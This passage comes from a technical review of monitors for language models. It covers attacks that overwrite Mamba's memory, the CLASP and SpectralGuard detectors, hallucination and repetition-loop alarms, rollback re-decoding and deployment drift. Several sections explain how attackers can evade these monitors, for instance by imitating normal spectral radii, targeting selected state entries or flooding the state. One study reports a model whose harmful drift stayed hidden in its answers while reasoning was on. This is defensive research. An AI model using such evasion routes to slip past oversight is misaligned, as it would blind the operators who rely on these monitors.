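The passage helped the attack much more on Jamba than on the smaller Llama, and it hindered the attack on the larger Llama. This is consistent with the passage weakening Jamba's memory of its original task. But the three models also differ in size and training, and the passage's effect differs more between the two Llamas, which are both transformers, than between the smaller Llama and Jamba.

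### Whether the damage lasts

Some of the earlier information may have survived the overwriting that Le Mercier and colleagues call irreversible. In their tests, the seven phrases lowered Mamba's accuracy by an average of 7.6 points without a warning or a reminder, and by 5.5 points with a closing reminder of which abstract mattered. The difference is too small to prove recovery, but any real recovery would have to rely on details still in the state, because the reminder gives only a paper's title.

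Recurrent models that observe a changing world can also recover through new observations. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested agents that control simulated machines from camera images and keep a recurrent estimate of the situation. Attackers slightly altered some of the images. Unaltered images partly corrected the estimate if they arrived often enough, but attacks on every second image still did substantial harm. Attacks early in a run could also influence decisions made after the attacks stopped. A model that reads a contract once does not see the first page again, so it is probably less likely to recover.

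*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of such agents, distinguishes whether the state is wrong now from whether later updates preserve the error. It also points out that an estimate can pass a residual test and still misrepresent the world. Poisoned Mamba is an extreme case, because replaying the same tokens would reproduce the poisoned state.

### The length of a block's output

Le Mercier and colleagues then looked for a sign of the attack inside Mamba-2.8B, which has 64 blocks. They measured the length of each block's output vector at the first token after the phrase. In blocks 28 to 37, longer vectors correlated with lower scores on the retrieval test, most strongly in block 29 (−0.97). They proposed monitoring these lengths while the model runs.

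The correlation rests on only eight points, one for each phrase and one for the prompt without a phrase, and block 29 is the best of 64. It also appears to depend on a scoring error that Le Mercier and colleagues later found. For one phrase, their program marked every answer wrong because it cut off the first letter. Scored correctly, Mamba's accuracy with this phrase was 59.7%, close to normal, but the phrase produces the longest output in block 29, at 12.06 compared with 9.49 for a clean prompt.

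The published lengths have a correlation of about −0.2 with the corrected scores, averaged over the four versions of the prompt. Putting the mistaken zero back into the results for prompts with only the reminder restores the −0.97. Leaving out the phrase with that score gives a correlation of −0.76 across seven points. That may reflect a real effect, but an alarm on block 29 would react most strongly to one of the two phrases that did the least harm.

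The length of a vector also doesn't show its direction, which may matter more. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues found that Mamba routes information through a few dominant directions, with a bottleneck at layer 20.

### CLASP, a filter in front of the main model

Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, use more of each output vector. CLASP runs a document through its own copy of Mamba-2.8B before the main model reads it. For every token it records 409 numbers:

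- 45 individual entries of the block outputs. They come from 13 positions in the vector that reacted to attack phrases, each read in at least two blocks.
- 14 summary figures for each of 26 blocks, such as the vector's length, mean and largest entry, which makes 364.

A classifier built from many decision trees turns these numbers into a probability that the token belongs to an attack. CLASP flags the document if any token's probability exceeds a threshold.

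The classifier classifies each token separately, without using the numbers for neighbouring tokens. Le Mercier and colleagues chose this to keep it from simply memorizing the 15 attack phrases in their data. As a result, it often can't distinguish a word that opens an attack from one that opens an ordinary heading. However, it may still recognize a familiar phrase by its last token, because Mamba's output at each token depends on the text before it.

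The test used 2,483 résumés, each in three versions. The first was unchanged, the second contained one or two attack phrases, and the third contained similar but harmless phrases in the same places. The table gives F1 scores in percent for a version of CLASP that uses the 200 most informative of the 409 numbers.

| Attack phrases in the test | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All present in training | 99.3 | 95.9 |
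| One phrase missing from training | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| A whole family missing from training | 91.6 | 79.2 |

The last row averages three families of phrases, with document scores of 94.3%, 98.3% and 82.2%. CLASP performed worst on a family that mixes special marker tokens with phrases about deleted or unsafe content.

These scores overstate how well the monitor would detect new attacks, because Le Mercier and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on each test set. At the token level, the best threshold was 0.36 for familiar phrases but between 0.06 and 0.26 for the unfamiliar families. Le Mercier and colleagues say that a threshold set on known phrases will miss more of the new ones.

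Attacks would probably be much rarer in real use than in the test, where a third of the documents contained one. The published precision and recall imply that CLASP flagged about 0.4% of the attack-free documents when the phrases were familiar, and about 9% in the hardest case. If one résumé in 1,000 contained an attack, CLASP would raise roughly four false alarms per attack in the first case and 92 in the second. Half of the attack-free documents contained phrases designed to resemble attacks, so the false-alarm rates on ordinary résumés might be lower. The most confident false alarms involved semicolons, dashes and the pronoun "I". Some people may use these more than others, so Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review every flagged document.

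CLASP may detect hostile wording rather than damage to memory. One of its 15 attack phrases appeared to affect Mamba mostly because of the scoring error, while one of its 15 harmless phrases lowered Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 points. If the classifier measured lost memory, its output should often differ from those two labels, making high scores harder to achieve.

Because CLASP runs as a separate program, it can protect a model whose internals the operator can't inspect. But it measures how a text affects its own Mamba model, and Kimi K3 or Nemotron may react differently to the same text. It processes 1,032 tokens a second on one GPU and 32 CPU cores, so a typical résumé takes just over a second, but a million-token document takes 16 minutes. Le Mercier and colleagues did not test it on documents other than résumés or against attackers who know about the filter.

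### SpectralGuard and the memory horizon

Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, monitors the rate of forgetting inside the model itself. Because Mamba's transition matrix is diagonal, its spectral radius at a given token is simply the largest decay factor in the layer. Bonetto uses the radius to set an upper limit on the memory horizon, the number of tokens for which a stored value can remain distinguishable from newer input. If the radius ρ stays constant and one leaves out terms for the relative size of the old state and the new input, the limit is

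H = ln(1/ε) / ln(1/ρ)

where ε is the smallest fraction of the value that still counts as remembered. With ε at 0.00001, the horizon is about 1,150 tokens for a radius of 0.99, 570 for 0.98, 109 for 0.90 and 10 for 0.32.

Bonetto also gives a memory of 1,150 tokens for a radius of 0.99 but 1.17 million for 0.98, even though a smaller radius means faster forgetting and so a shorter memory. To reach 1.17 million, the formula's numerator would have to be about 23,600 instead of 11.5, and the omitted terms can't plausibly make up that difference. The paper's main claim is that an attack shrinks the memory from millions of tokens to dozens, but for the radii it reports, 0.98 and 0.32, the formula gives a drop from about 570 tokens to 10.

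The basic monitor raises an alarm if the lowest radius in the last ten tokens falls below 0.30. A more elaborate version summarizes the radius in each of Mamba-130M's 24 layers and passes the resulting 48 numbers to a logistic classifier. This version slows text generation by about 15%.

### How well the radius separates attacks from ordinary text

The table gives Bonetto's results for Mamba-130M, in percent. In each test, half the prompts were attacks.

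| Monitor | Attacker | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Unaware of the monitor | 70 | 67 | 61.9 |
| One layer | Evades the threshold | 30 | 32 | 37.0 |
| All layers | Unaware of the monitor | 98 | 6 | 96.1 |
| All layers | Imitates normal radii in all layers | 80 | 10 | 84.2 |

The single-layer monitor is close to useless. On all three sizes of Mamba that Bonetto tested, its F1 was below the 66.7% that flagging every prompt would give, and its false-alarm rate was between 67% and 72%. On Mamba-130M, the mean radius was 0.9090 for attack prompts and 0.9086 for ordinary ones. When attackers tried to evade the threshold, their prompts had a higher mean radius than ordinary text (0.910 compared with 0.894), so the monitor flagged ordinary prompts slightly more often than attacks.

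Bonetto also tested a monitor based on the length of internal vectors, similar to what Le Mercier and colleagues proposed for block 29. Bonetto's monitor had an F1 of 56%.

The classifier that uses all layers does much better, but it may not be detecting corrupted memory. Its ordinary prompts were sentences from Wikipedia, and its attack prompts were text with the words shuffled. A classifier could learn to tell these apart without learning anything about memory. The radii in one layer were almost identical for both kinds of prompt, so they give no evidence that shuffled text makes the model forget. Even if the scores held for real attacks, a false-alarm rate of 6% would be too high where attacks are rare.

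Bonetto does report lost memory in a separate experiment, which optimized prompts to lower the radius. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 19.8% as the radius fell from 0.98 to 0.32. In further tests, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 18.7% on school mathematics problems and from 48% to 12% on short Python programs. The scores before the attack are hard to believe for a model with 130 million parameters and no extra training. Mamba-2.8B, which is more than 20 times as large, correctly answered only 61.5% of true-or-false questions about an abstract it had just read.

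SpectralGuard also needs a new threshold for each architecture. In Zamba2-2.7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers, the mean radius was 0.294 for ordinary prompts and 0.256 for attacks. The default threshold of 0.30 would therefore flag a typical ordinary prompt. Bonetto lowered the threshold to 0.271 and reported an F1 of 89.1%. This score measures how well the monitor recognized attack prompts, and Bonetto notes that the attention layers may hide the attacks' effect on the model's answers.

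### The critical radius

Bonetto argues that memory fails abruptly when the radius falls below about 0.90. In a recall test on Mamba-130M, accuracy was above 80% when the radius was at least 0.95 and below 30% when it was under 0.85. The correlation between radius and accuracy was 0.49, so the radius accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. In another set of runs, the radius and two related measures together accounted for only 2%.

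To show that a low radius causes the loss, Bonetto capped the radius by scaling down the decay factors during a run. Recall accuracy was 100% without a cap, 0% with a cap of 0.99 in every layer, and 2% with that cap in only one layer. Stricter caps, down to 0.50, gave 0% or 1%.

The experiment shows that tampering with the recurrence can ruin recall, but it doesn't locate a threshold. If the critical value were 0.90, a limit of 0.99 should have done little harm. Whenever the radius exceeds the limit, the procedure shrinks every factor in the layer, even those already well below it, to values that did not occur in training. A useful control would shrink only the fast-forgetting entries by the same amount. If that also ruined recall, the largest factor would not be the explanation.

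The alarm threshold of 0.30 doesn't fit a critical radius of 0.90 either. An attack that lowered the radius to 0.5 would shorten the horizon to about 17 tokens without triggering the basic monitor. Bonetto supports the 0.30 threshold with a test in which it gave an F1 of 100%, compared with 95% at 0.35 and 89% at 0.40, all without false alarms. These results are impossible on a single set of prompts under the rule the paper describes. Raising the threshold can only add alarms, so a monitor that catches every attack at 0.30 must also catch every attack at 0.40.

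### What an output-only detector can miss

Bonetto also claims to prove that a monitor must read the model's internal state. According to the theorem, for any detector that reads only the model's output, some input passes the detector and still pushes the radius below the critical value. This is false as stated, because no input passes a detector that always raises the alarm. The theorem needs at least the assumption that the detector accepts output that looks normal.

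The proof makes two further assumptions. The first is that some sequence of tokens can produce the step size that gives the required radius. The proof infers that this step size exists because the radius changes continuously with the step size, but a model has a finite vocabulary, and there may be no sequence of tokens that produces it. The second is that an optimizer will find a prompt that both lowers the radius and keeps the output close to normal, but it can easily stop at a prompt that does only one.

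Even a repaired theorem would be about the radius, not memory. The attack would have done little harm if the model's answers stayed close to normal on every question. If some became wrong, a detector could catch the errors by comparing them with the correct answers. For example, an operator could put a code word at the start of the text and ask for it later. A correct reply would show that the code word had survived, but other information could still have been lost.

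The retrieval test partly supports the argument, though. Mamba answered every question with a valid "True" or "False", even after phrases that had reduced its accuracy to near chance. A detector that checked only whether replies looked normal would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Bonetto also concludes that an attack can't look like ordinary text and still do much damage, but in one group of attacks in the paper, the more damaging ones were harder to recognize from their wording. The strongest attack in this group lowered the mean radius by 0.56, and a detector that used only the words had an AUROC of 70% against it. The weakest lowered the mean radius by 0.08, and the detector's AUROC was 91%.

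### Memory loss at a high radius

According to a second theorem, SpectralGuard catches every effective attack on memory and never flags a harmless prompt. The proof relies largely on assuming that every effective attack lowers the radius below the threshold and that harmless text never does. One step also wrongly treats 0.56 as less than 0.30. That mistake is easy to repair because it concerns the error in estimating the radius, and for Mamba a program can read the largest decay factor directly. The assumption about attacks is the more serious weakness. The formula for the memory horizon can't justify it, because the formula shows that a low radius makes memory short, but memory can also be short when the radius is high.

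The radius is the largest decay factor in the state, so it can look healthy even when most entries decay quickly. Suppose 99 entries have a decay factor of 0.3 and one has a factor of 0.99. The radius is 0.99, but after ten tokens the 99 entries hold only about six millionths of their original values, while the slow entry still holds 90%. Bonetto acknowledges that an attack on selected entries could evade the monitor in this way.

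Averaging the radius over tokens can also hide a loss. If an entry's factor is 0.99 for nine tokens and 0.01 for one, the average is 0.892, and 0.9% of the stored value survives. A constant factor of 0.892 over ten tokens gives the same average, but 32% survives. The basic monitor would catch the single low value because it tracks the minimum over ten tokens. A classifier that receives only averages would miss it, although one that also receives a measure of spread might catch it.

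*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models* (Parmar, 2026) describes two other attacks that may not lower the radius. One floods the fixed-size state with so much varied content that the model can no longer pick out what it stored earlier. The other plants a signal that takes effect thousands of tokens later. Such a signal can survive only if some entries in the state decay slowly, so a low-radius alarm would not go off. Parmar's tests on trained models are pending, so both attacks remain predictions.

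Parmar also proposes measuring damage as the share of tokens at which the attacked state differs from a clean one by more than a set distance. In a pilot test on genetic sequences, a targeted attack scored 0.519 and random changes scored 0.086. The measure is useful for research but can't serve as an alarm, because the operator of a running model has no clean version of the hostile text for comparison.

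In Mamba, a program can track decay exactly by multiplying together each entry's decay factors, token by token, after the model reads an instruction. It can then report what fraction of the entries still hold at least, say, half of what they held when the model read the instruction. In the example with 99 fast entries and one slow one, that fraction would be 1% after ten tokens, while the radius stayed at 0.99. This calculation would not detect flooding, because new content can outweigh a value that has hardly decayed. It also treats all entries alike, though the model may still follow the instruction perfectly if it is stored in the one slow entry. Nobody yet has a reliable way to find out which entries store the instruction.

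## Change-point alarms within an answer and across a deployment

Tests of CLASP and SpectralGuard measured whether the monitors recognized an attack, but not how soon. The delay matters when a model writes directly to a reader, who has already seen every token produced before the alarm. To measure it, researchers need texts marked with the onset, the first token of the failure. A company that runs a model for months has the same problem on a longer timescale, and wants to know whether the answers have become worse and how many requests pass before anyone notices.

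### The start of a made-up passage as a change-point

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the first hallucinated, or made-up, token of an answer as a change-point. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents, in which people marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 answers averaging 126 tokens, and 943 contain at least one hallucinated passage.

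In the training data, the next token was made up after 0.44% of faithful tokens and after 90.7% of made-up ones. Made-up passages therefore start rarely and last about 11 tokens on average.

The detector receives 33 numbers for each token, none of which comes from the writing model's hidden state. They include statistics of the text, the probabilities the writing model assigned to its tokens, and a separate model's assessment of whether the documents support the sentence.

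Page's CUSUM needs to know how these numbers are distributed before and after the onset. Itkin first described them with normal distributions that ignore correlations between the 33 numbers. The resulting test took about 41 tokens to react, because a score based on the wrong distributions adds up mostly noise. A small recurrent network, a GRU, worked better. It learns from the marked answers to estimate the probability p that the current token is made up, and the CUSUM then adds up

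s(t) = ln[p/(1 − p)] − k

The first term is the log-odds. The constant k is the midpoint between the average log-odds of faithful tokens and that of made-up tokens. If these averages were −3.6 and −2.0, k would be −2.8 and the scores would average −0.8 before the onset and +0.8 after it, close to what Itkin measured.

Itkin calls this a learned CUSUM because the network learns the score that Page's test would calculate from known distributions. With enough data and a perfect network, the method approaches the best possible test. Each score from a real GRU already reflects earlier tokens, so successive scores have a correlation of 0.94 and the CUSUM counts much of the same evidence repeatedly. Itkin therefore sets the threshold by running the detector on answers without made-up passages.

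### How fast and how often it reacts

The table compares four detectors at an average run length of 100 tokens. An onset counts as caught if the first alarm comes at the onset or later in the same answer.

| Detector | Average delay when caught, in tokens | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| GRU output with a threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
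| GRU output with a CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

Most of the improvement comes from scoring each token better. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one built from decision trees saved 12.9 tokens. Adding up the tree scores in a CUSUM saved another 4.5. Switching from the trees to the GRU saved another 1.9 tokens, which could be due to chance.

The delay of 11.5 tokens leaves out the 76% of onsets that the detector missed. When Itkin counts each miss as a delay lasting the rest of the answer, the detectors' average delays rise to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even when the detector catches an onset, the alarm often comes too late to stop the passage, since about two thirds of made-up passages end within 11 tokens.

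Itkin's comparison does not include random alarms, which would do surprisingly well. Suppose an answer has 126 tokens and the made-up content starts at the 50th. That leaves about as many tokens after the onset as Itkin's figures for missed onsets imply. An alarm that goes off at random on 1% of tokens would catch this onset 33% of the time, with an average delay of 33 tokens, or 62 tokens counting misses. By this rough calculation, the learned CUSUM catches no more onsets than random alarms would, but it reacts much faster to those it catches.

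### The theoretical figure of 1.3 tokens

Lorden's formula divides the logarithm of the run length by the evidence per token. Itkin estimates this evidence at 3.5 units, which gives ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. A different estimate of the evidence gives 1.6 tokens.

Itkin treats the result as a minimum, but at a run length of only 100 it is better read as a rough guide. The formula is asymptotic. It also assumes that the evidence from different tokens is independent, but several of the 33 numbers are averages over many tokens. Finally, it assumes that the change lasts, and a passage of 11 tokens is short.

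Part of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens arises because the GRU's score captures only 0.78 of the 3.5 units per token. With that lower value, the same formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two is harder to explain. The formula ignores the correlation between scores, but the standard correction for it overshoots and predicts about 126 tokens. According to Itkin, both calculations fail because they describe long waits, whereas this detector reacts in about 11 tokens, before the correlation has faded.

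Several attempts to close the gap failed. Rescaling the network's confidence can't help, because it multiplies the scores and the threshold by the same factor. Generating each answer five more times and checking for contradictions added information to the features, but the retrained detector was no faster. A CUSUM on the GRU's own 64-number internal state took 12.7 tokens to raise an alarm.

One reason is that made-up text differs from faithful text more in the spread of the 33 numbers than in their averages, and this kind of CUSUM responds to averages. Itkin suggests that readings from inside the model that wrote the text might separate the two better, but did not test any.

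### False alarms per token and per answer

An average run length of 100 tokens allows too many false alarms per answer. Itkin notes that an answer of about 120 tokens gives the detector about 120 chances to raise one. At this run length, the average is 1.2 false alarms per faultless answer. If the chances were independent, 70% of faultless answers would trigger at least one false alarm. The real share is probably lower because false alarms tend to bunch together.

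Limiting false alarms to 1% of answers instead would require a rate of about one per 12,000 tokens. Lorden's formula then gives about twice the delay, since ln(12,000) is about twice ln(100). This increase is modest in theory, but the detector will more often reach the end of an answer before it has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

The number of tokens between false alarms matters when transcribing or translating a continuous stream, while a chatbot's operator cares about how many customers have an answer interrupted by a false alarm. A per-answer limit also requires a lower false-alarm rate per token in long answers, because the same limit has to cover more tokens.

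### Early warning and detection

An alarm during a failure comes too late for some purposes. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, separate three tasks that a monitor might have: judging a finished answer, detecting a failure in progress, and warning before it begins. Their evaluation method, PREWARN, works for any failure with a marked onset:

1. Set the threshold on one set of answers so that the monitor stays within a chosen error rate, such as false alarms on 5% of healthy answers.
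2. Run the monitor on new answers with that threshold.
3. Compare the position of each alarm with the onset.

Most earlier evaluations of such monitors used AUROC, which compares the scores of whole answers. An answer's score is usually its highest token score, regardless of where that token occurs. Suppose two monitors both reach 0.9 on a bad answer, one 200 tokens before the onset and the other 3,000 tokens after it. If no good answer scores above 0.5, both monitors have a perfect AUROC, even though only the first reached 0.9 early enough to have prevented anything.

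In a repetition loop, a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. De Negri and colleagues show that a rule can detect these loops with a high AUROC but raise its alarm only when the answer is over. The rule marks the last token of any answer cut off at the limit. Its AUROC is at least 99.88% on all three models they tested, but its alarm typically comes about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop began.

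### Repetition loops in three transformers

In the test, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with up to 4,096 tokens per answer. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the onset of each loop, which is the first token of the loop's first round, before any repetition is visible. People checked these labels in the test sets.

Linear probes take the activation vector of one layer as input, and they were trained with the 256 tokens before the onset labeled as positive. The table shows results on new prompts from the same sources, with thresholds set so that 5% of healthy answers trigger a false alarm.

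| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that loop | 3.2% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| Probe's first alarm comes before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| The same for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median position of the probe's first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| Healthy answers with an alarm | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The early-alarm percentages cover only loops that triggered an alarm at some point. Nearly all loops did so with the probes, but only about a third did with random alarms, so the probes' advantage is larger than it appears in those two rows.

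De Negri and colleagues also trained small additions to the layers below the probe, which require running those layers a second time. Across both designs, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset on Apertus and Llama, and 44 to 108 tokens after it on Mistral. The additions made the probes mark many more tokens before the onset but hardly increased the share of loops with an early alarm.

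On Apertus and Llama, the probes marked more and more tokens as the loop approached, which suggests that the activations carry a signal of the loop before it begins. On Mistral, the number of marked tokens did not rise, so the signal may not exist there until the loop begins. Rules based only on repeated text or unusual confidence gave little more early warning than random alarms.

Part of the probes' signal may come from the length of the answer. On Apertus and Llama, a loop usually begins where a healthy answer would have ended, and the probes also mark more tokens in long healthy answers. On prompts from two sources not included in the training data, the share of loops with an early alarm fell to 20% for the simpler Llama probe and 12% for the Mistral one. Both probes still detected almost every loop eventually.

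False alarms are also numerous relative to real loops, because loops are rare. In 1,000 answers from Apertus, the simpler probe would flag all 32 loops, 21 of them in time, along with 54 healthy answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. Checking the healthy answers more closely takes little extra work, but cutting them off might do more harm than the loops do.

### Going back and trying again

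A program can respond to an alarm by deleting the latest part of an answer and letting the model write it again. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues built such a system in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (2026), using a 4-bit compressed, 1.5-billion-parameter transformer that solves mathematics problems.

Every 32 tokens, the monitor scores the latest 64. The score rises with the model's uncertainty, with repeated phrases and especially with growing confidence in those phrases. The monitor then computes q, roughly the fraction of reference scores from a similar position in an answer that are at least as high. It converts q into a betting factor, much as the conformal tests do, and keeps a running sum of the factors' logarithms, which it resets to zero whenever the sum falls below zero. A window with q = 0.01 adds 1.69 and one with q = 0.5 subtracts 0.58. The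 first threshold was 11.43, so seven windows in a row at q = 0.01, covering 256 tokens, trigger an alarm.

Overlapping windows share tokens, so the bets are not fair in the sense the proofs require. Ettifouri and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee and call the test only "CUSUM-shaped". They chose the threshold so that about 5% of correct practice answers would trigger an alarm. For the first set of problems, that meant three of 62 answers, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

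After an alarm, the program does the following:

1. It finds the place where the sum was last reset and goes back another 64 tokens.
2. It restores the text, the stored keys and values, the window scores, the record of repeated phrases and the CUSUM to what they were at that point.
3. It lets the model continue with a different sampling temperature, a penalty on repetition and a ban on the suspect phrases, and allows at most three attempts.

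Restoring everything together matters because the model would still attend to the deleted tokens if their keys and values stayed in memory. The CUSUM would also start the new attempt at the alarm threshold if it kept its old value.

On MATH-500, with three attempts at each of the 500 problems, accuracy rose from 54.73% to 56.40%. The system intervened in 22.6% of the attempts. It turned 53 wrong answers into right ones and 28 right answers into wrong ones, and it generated 5.14% more tokens in total. With interventions at random places, accuracy was 54.60%, though there were fewer than half as many of them.

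Going back isn't enough by itself to improve the answer. In one round of the test, the unmodified model scored 55.2%, the full system 56.2%, and a version that went back but changed nothing else 54.0%. Always going back 1,024 tokens gave 56.8%, so finding the exact place to go back to didn't seem to matter. Differences this small could be due to chance. Writing five complete answers and taking the most common result gave 70.0%, but took almost five times as much compute as the full system.

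The gain disappeared on Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems, where accuracy was 16.67% without the system and 16.60% with it. The recalibrated threshold was about four times as high, and the system intervened in only 4.6% of attempts. Ettifouri and colleagues suspect the model mostly lacked the ability to solve these problems, so a second attempt could recover little. Nobody had marked where the errors began, so the results don't show how quickly or reliably the monitor detects them.

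### What going back requires of a recurrent state

A transformer keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the program can return to an earlier token by ignoring the later ones. A recurrent layer overwrites its earlier state. In principle, one could run Mamba's update backwards by subtracting the new input and dividing by the decay factor, but over ten tokens with a decay factor of 0.3, this would multiply any rounding error by about 170,000.

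The server therefore has to save copies of the state or calculate it again. The same problem occurs in speculative decoding, which speeds up generation. A small model proposes several tokens, the large model checks them together, and the server must restore the state it had after the last accepted token. *SpecMamba* (2025) compares the two options and finds that saving every state works well for the small model but takes too much memory for the large one.

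*ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state of one recurrent layer in Nemotron-3-Super, a hybrid model from NVIDIA, takes 4 MiB per conversation, or about a million numbers. An attention layer in the same model needs 8,000 tokens to fill that much memory. In a model with 40 such recurrent layers, saving their states after every token of a 4,096-token answer would take 640 GiB, and saving them every 256 tokens would take 2.5 GiB.

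Their own method stores one earlier state, called a checkpoint, and the inputs that have arrived since. For Mamba-2, the current state is

S = (product of the decay factors) × checkpoint + sum of the decayed inputs

To go back three tokens, the program drops the last three inputs. The inputs are small compared with the state, so the method also reduces memory traffic and speeds up ordinary generation by 20% to 47% when a server handles 256 conversations at once.

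However, the buffer holds only 16 accepted inputs. When it is full, the program merges them into the checkpoint and can no longer separate them. Sixteen inputs are enough for speculative decoding, but the system for mathematics problems deleted about 940 tokens per attempt in which it intervened. A recurrent model would need older checkpoints to do the same. The server could restore the last checkpoint before the chosen point and feed in the tokens between that checkpoint and the chosen point.

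Part of the software for restoring a model's state already exists. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA saves recurrent states at regular intervals while the model reads a prompt, so that other requests can reuse them, a feature first written for Kimi K3. Each checkpoint also includes the latest few inputs to the convolution, a short filter in front of the recurrence. As with the mathematics system, a hybrid model would need its recurrent state, its keys and values, and the monitor all restored to the same token.

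The checkpoint must also be older than the fault. Returning to a clean state and repeating the same tokens corrects a flipped bit, but not the effect of a hostile passage in a document, because the passage would overwrite the memory again. The program would have to remove the passage or repeat the lost instruction after it. A late alarm makes both cases harder, since the server must keep older checkpoints and someone may already have acted on the model's output.

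### Drift from one request to the next

A recurrent model normally begins each conversation with an empty state or a saved state that already contains the system prompt, so it carries nothing over from earlier conversations. If its answers get worse from one month to the next, the cause must be something else, such as a change in the requests, the documents it receives or its weights, or a damaged saved state. A monitor for such drift needs one score per request instead of one per token.

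Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this score should come from the record of each interaction, including the prompt with its context, the response and any feedback from users or tools. The score could measure correctness, refusals or how often people correct the answer, depending on the purpose. A change-point test then checks the score for a lasting shift. After an alarm, the operator can recalibrate the system, switch to a fallback, ask people to review answers or suspend a feature. Error rates measured before the change may no longer hold, so the operator has to remeasure them.

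Xie would use internal representations "only as optional refinements". They differ from model to model, and outsiders often can't see them. An auditor can check a written record without access to the weights, and the record also covers the whole system. If a company's search engine starts to return last year's price list, the model's states may look normal while the answers are wrong. Xie's article makes a general case and doesn't test a monitor.

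### A change that the answers did not show

The best argument for monitoring a model's activations comes from a model that changed without the change showing in its answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Kaplan then used published software to measure how far each model's activations had moved in directions associated with undesirable traits.

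In Llama, the activations and the answers changed together as the share of harmful advice in the training data grew. The activations of Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons in writing before it answers, also changed steadily. But its answers to the test questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until three quarters of the training advice was harmful, and changed only at 90%. When Kaplan switched off the written reasoning, its answers changed steadily too.

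A monitor that read only the usual answers would have missed most of this change, which would have appeared as soon as an operator disabled reasoning to save money. Kaplan proposes testing with reasoning both on and off, which needs no access to the activations. So the result favours reading the activations over passively observing answers, but less clearly over asking well-chosen test questions.

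The study is also relevant to recurrent models. Liou and colleagues list the Qwen3.5 family among the hybrids, so Qwen3.5-9B probably has recurrent layers. But the readings came from its activation vectors, so they provide little evidence of what its recurrent state contained. The study also compared versions of a model after training and did not run a change-point test on live requests.

### A shift that internal signals missed

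In other cases, the outputs are more informative. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as possible topics for a news article. The researchers changed how often each topic occurred, and a test that counted the chosen topics detected 95% to 99% of the shifts that tests based on confidence or hidden-state vectors missed.

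If the share of sports articles doubles and nothing else changes, each one still looks like the earlier sports articles. Its vector lies close to earlier vectors, and the model's confidence stays the same.

The successful test compares the counts in a window of 50 decisions with the usual counts. If four topics are normally equally common, each should appear 12.5 times in a window. For a window with 26 sports articles and eight articles on each other topic, squaring each difference from 12.5, dividing it by 12.5 and adding the results gives 19.4. By chance alone, this total would exceed 7.8 in about one window in 20. Saeed and colleagues used simulation to set their threshold so that at most 5% of whole streams without a shift would trigger an alarm.

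An alarm of this kind may reflect a harmless change in what users ask about, such as more football questions during a World Cup. The hidden-state test in this comparison measured only how unusual each input was, and a test on the proportions of different kinds of hidden state might have worked as well. Here, the source of the numbers matters less than whether the score responds to the change the operator cares about.

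### When normal behaviour keeps changing

Many deployed systems are supposed to change, for example because they store new facts. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents (programs built on a language model) that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. The monitor reduced the group's behaviour to one number per step and tracked that number on a chart like Shewhart's.

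When the limits were fixed using data from an early period, the chart soon raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. Limits based on the latest 200 steps adjusted as the agents learned and avoided most of these alarms, but still detected an agent that suddenly began to give planted answers.

But a moving baseline adapts to a lasting change. If the number jumps from 10 to 12 and stays there, the 200 steps used for comparison will eventually all have values around 12. Helm and colleagues prove that, for independent measurements, the chance of an alarm then returns to the false-alarm rate. A gradual enough change may never stand out. The same problem affects a CUSUM that keeps re-estimating its baseline, and Malone's predictor, which refits at every token.

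Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can ignore all legitimate learning and still detect every harmful change. They think internal activations, reasoning or tool use might reveal a harmful change earlier, but they expect the same conflict to remain. An observer for a water tank avoids this conflict because it uses equations for how the water should move. There are no comparable equations for how a group of agents should learn, so someone has to decide which changes are acceptable.

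### An alarm based on missed answers

Measuring errors directly removes part of this difficulty, because a harmless change does not change the error rate. Dubey and Huo (2026) do this in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* for a service that searches several document collections and returns a short list of possible answers. A miss is a list without the correct answer. Before using a new configuration, the operator tests it on fresh questions and calculates an upper limit b for its miss rate.

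The monitor then bets that misses will exceed the limit, in the same way as e-detectors bet on bounded readings. Starting with one unit of money, it multiplies the total after each question by

1 + λ(M − b)

M is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. With b = 0.1 and λ = 2, a miss multiplies the money by 2.8 and a correct list multiplies it by 0.8. If 30% of lists are misses, the money typically reaches the main test's alarm threshold of 40 units after about 24 questions. If the miss rate rises to only 15%, reaching the threshold would take about 300 questions, even with the best λ for that rate.

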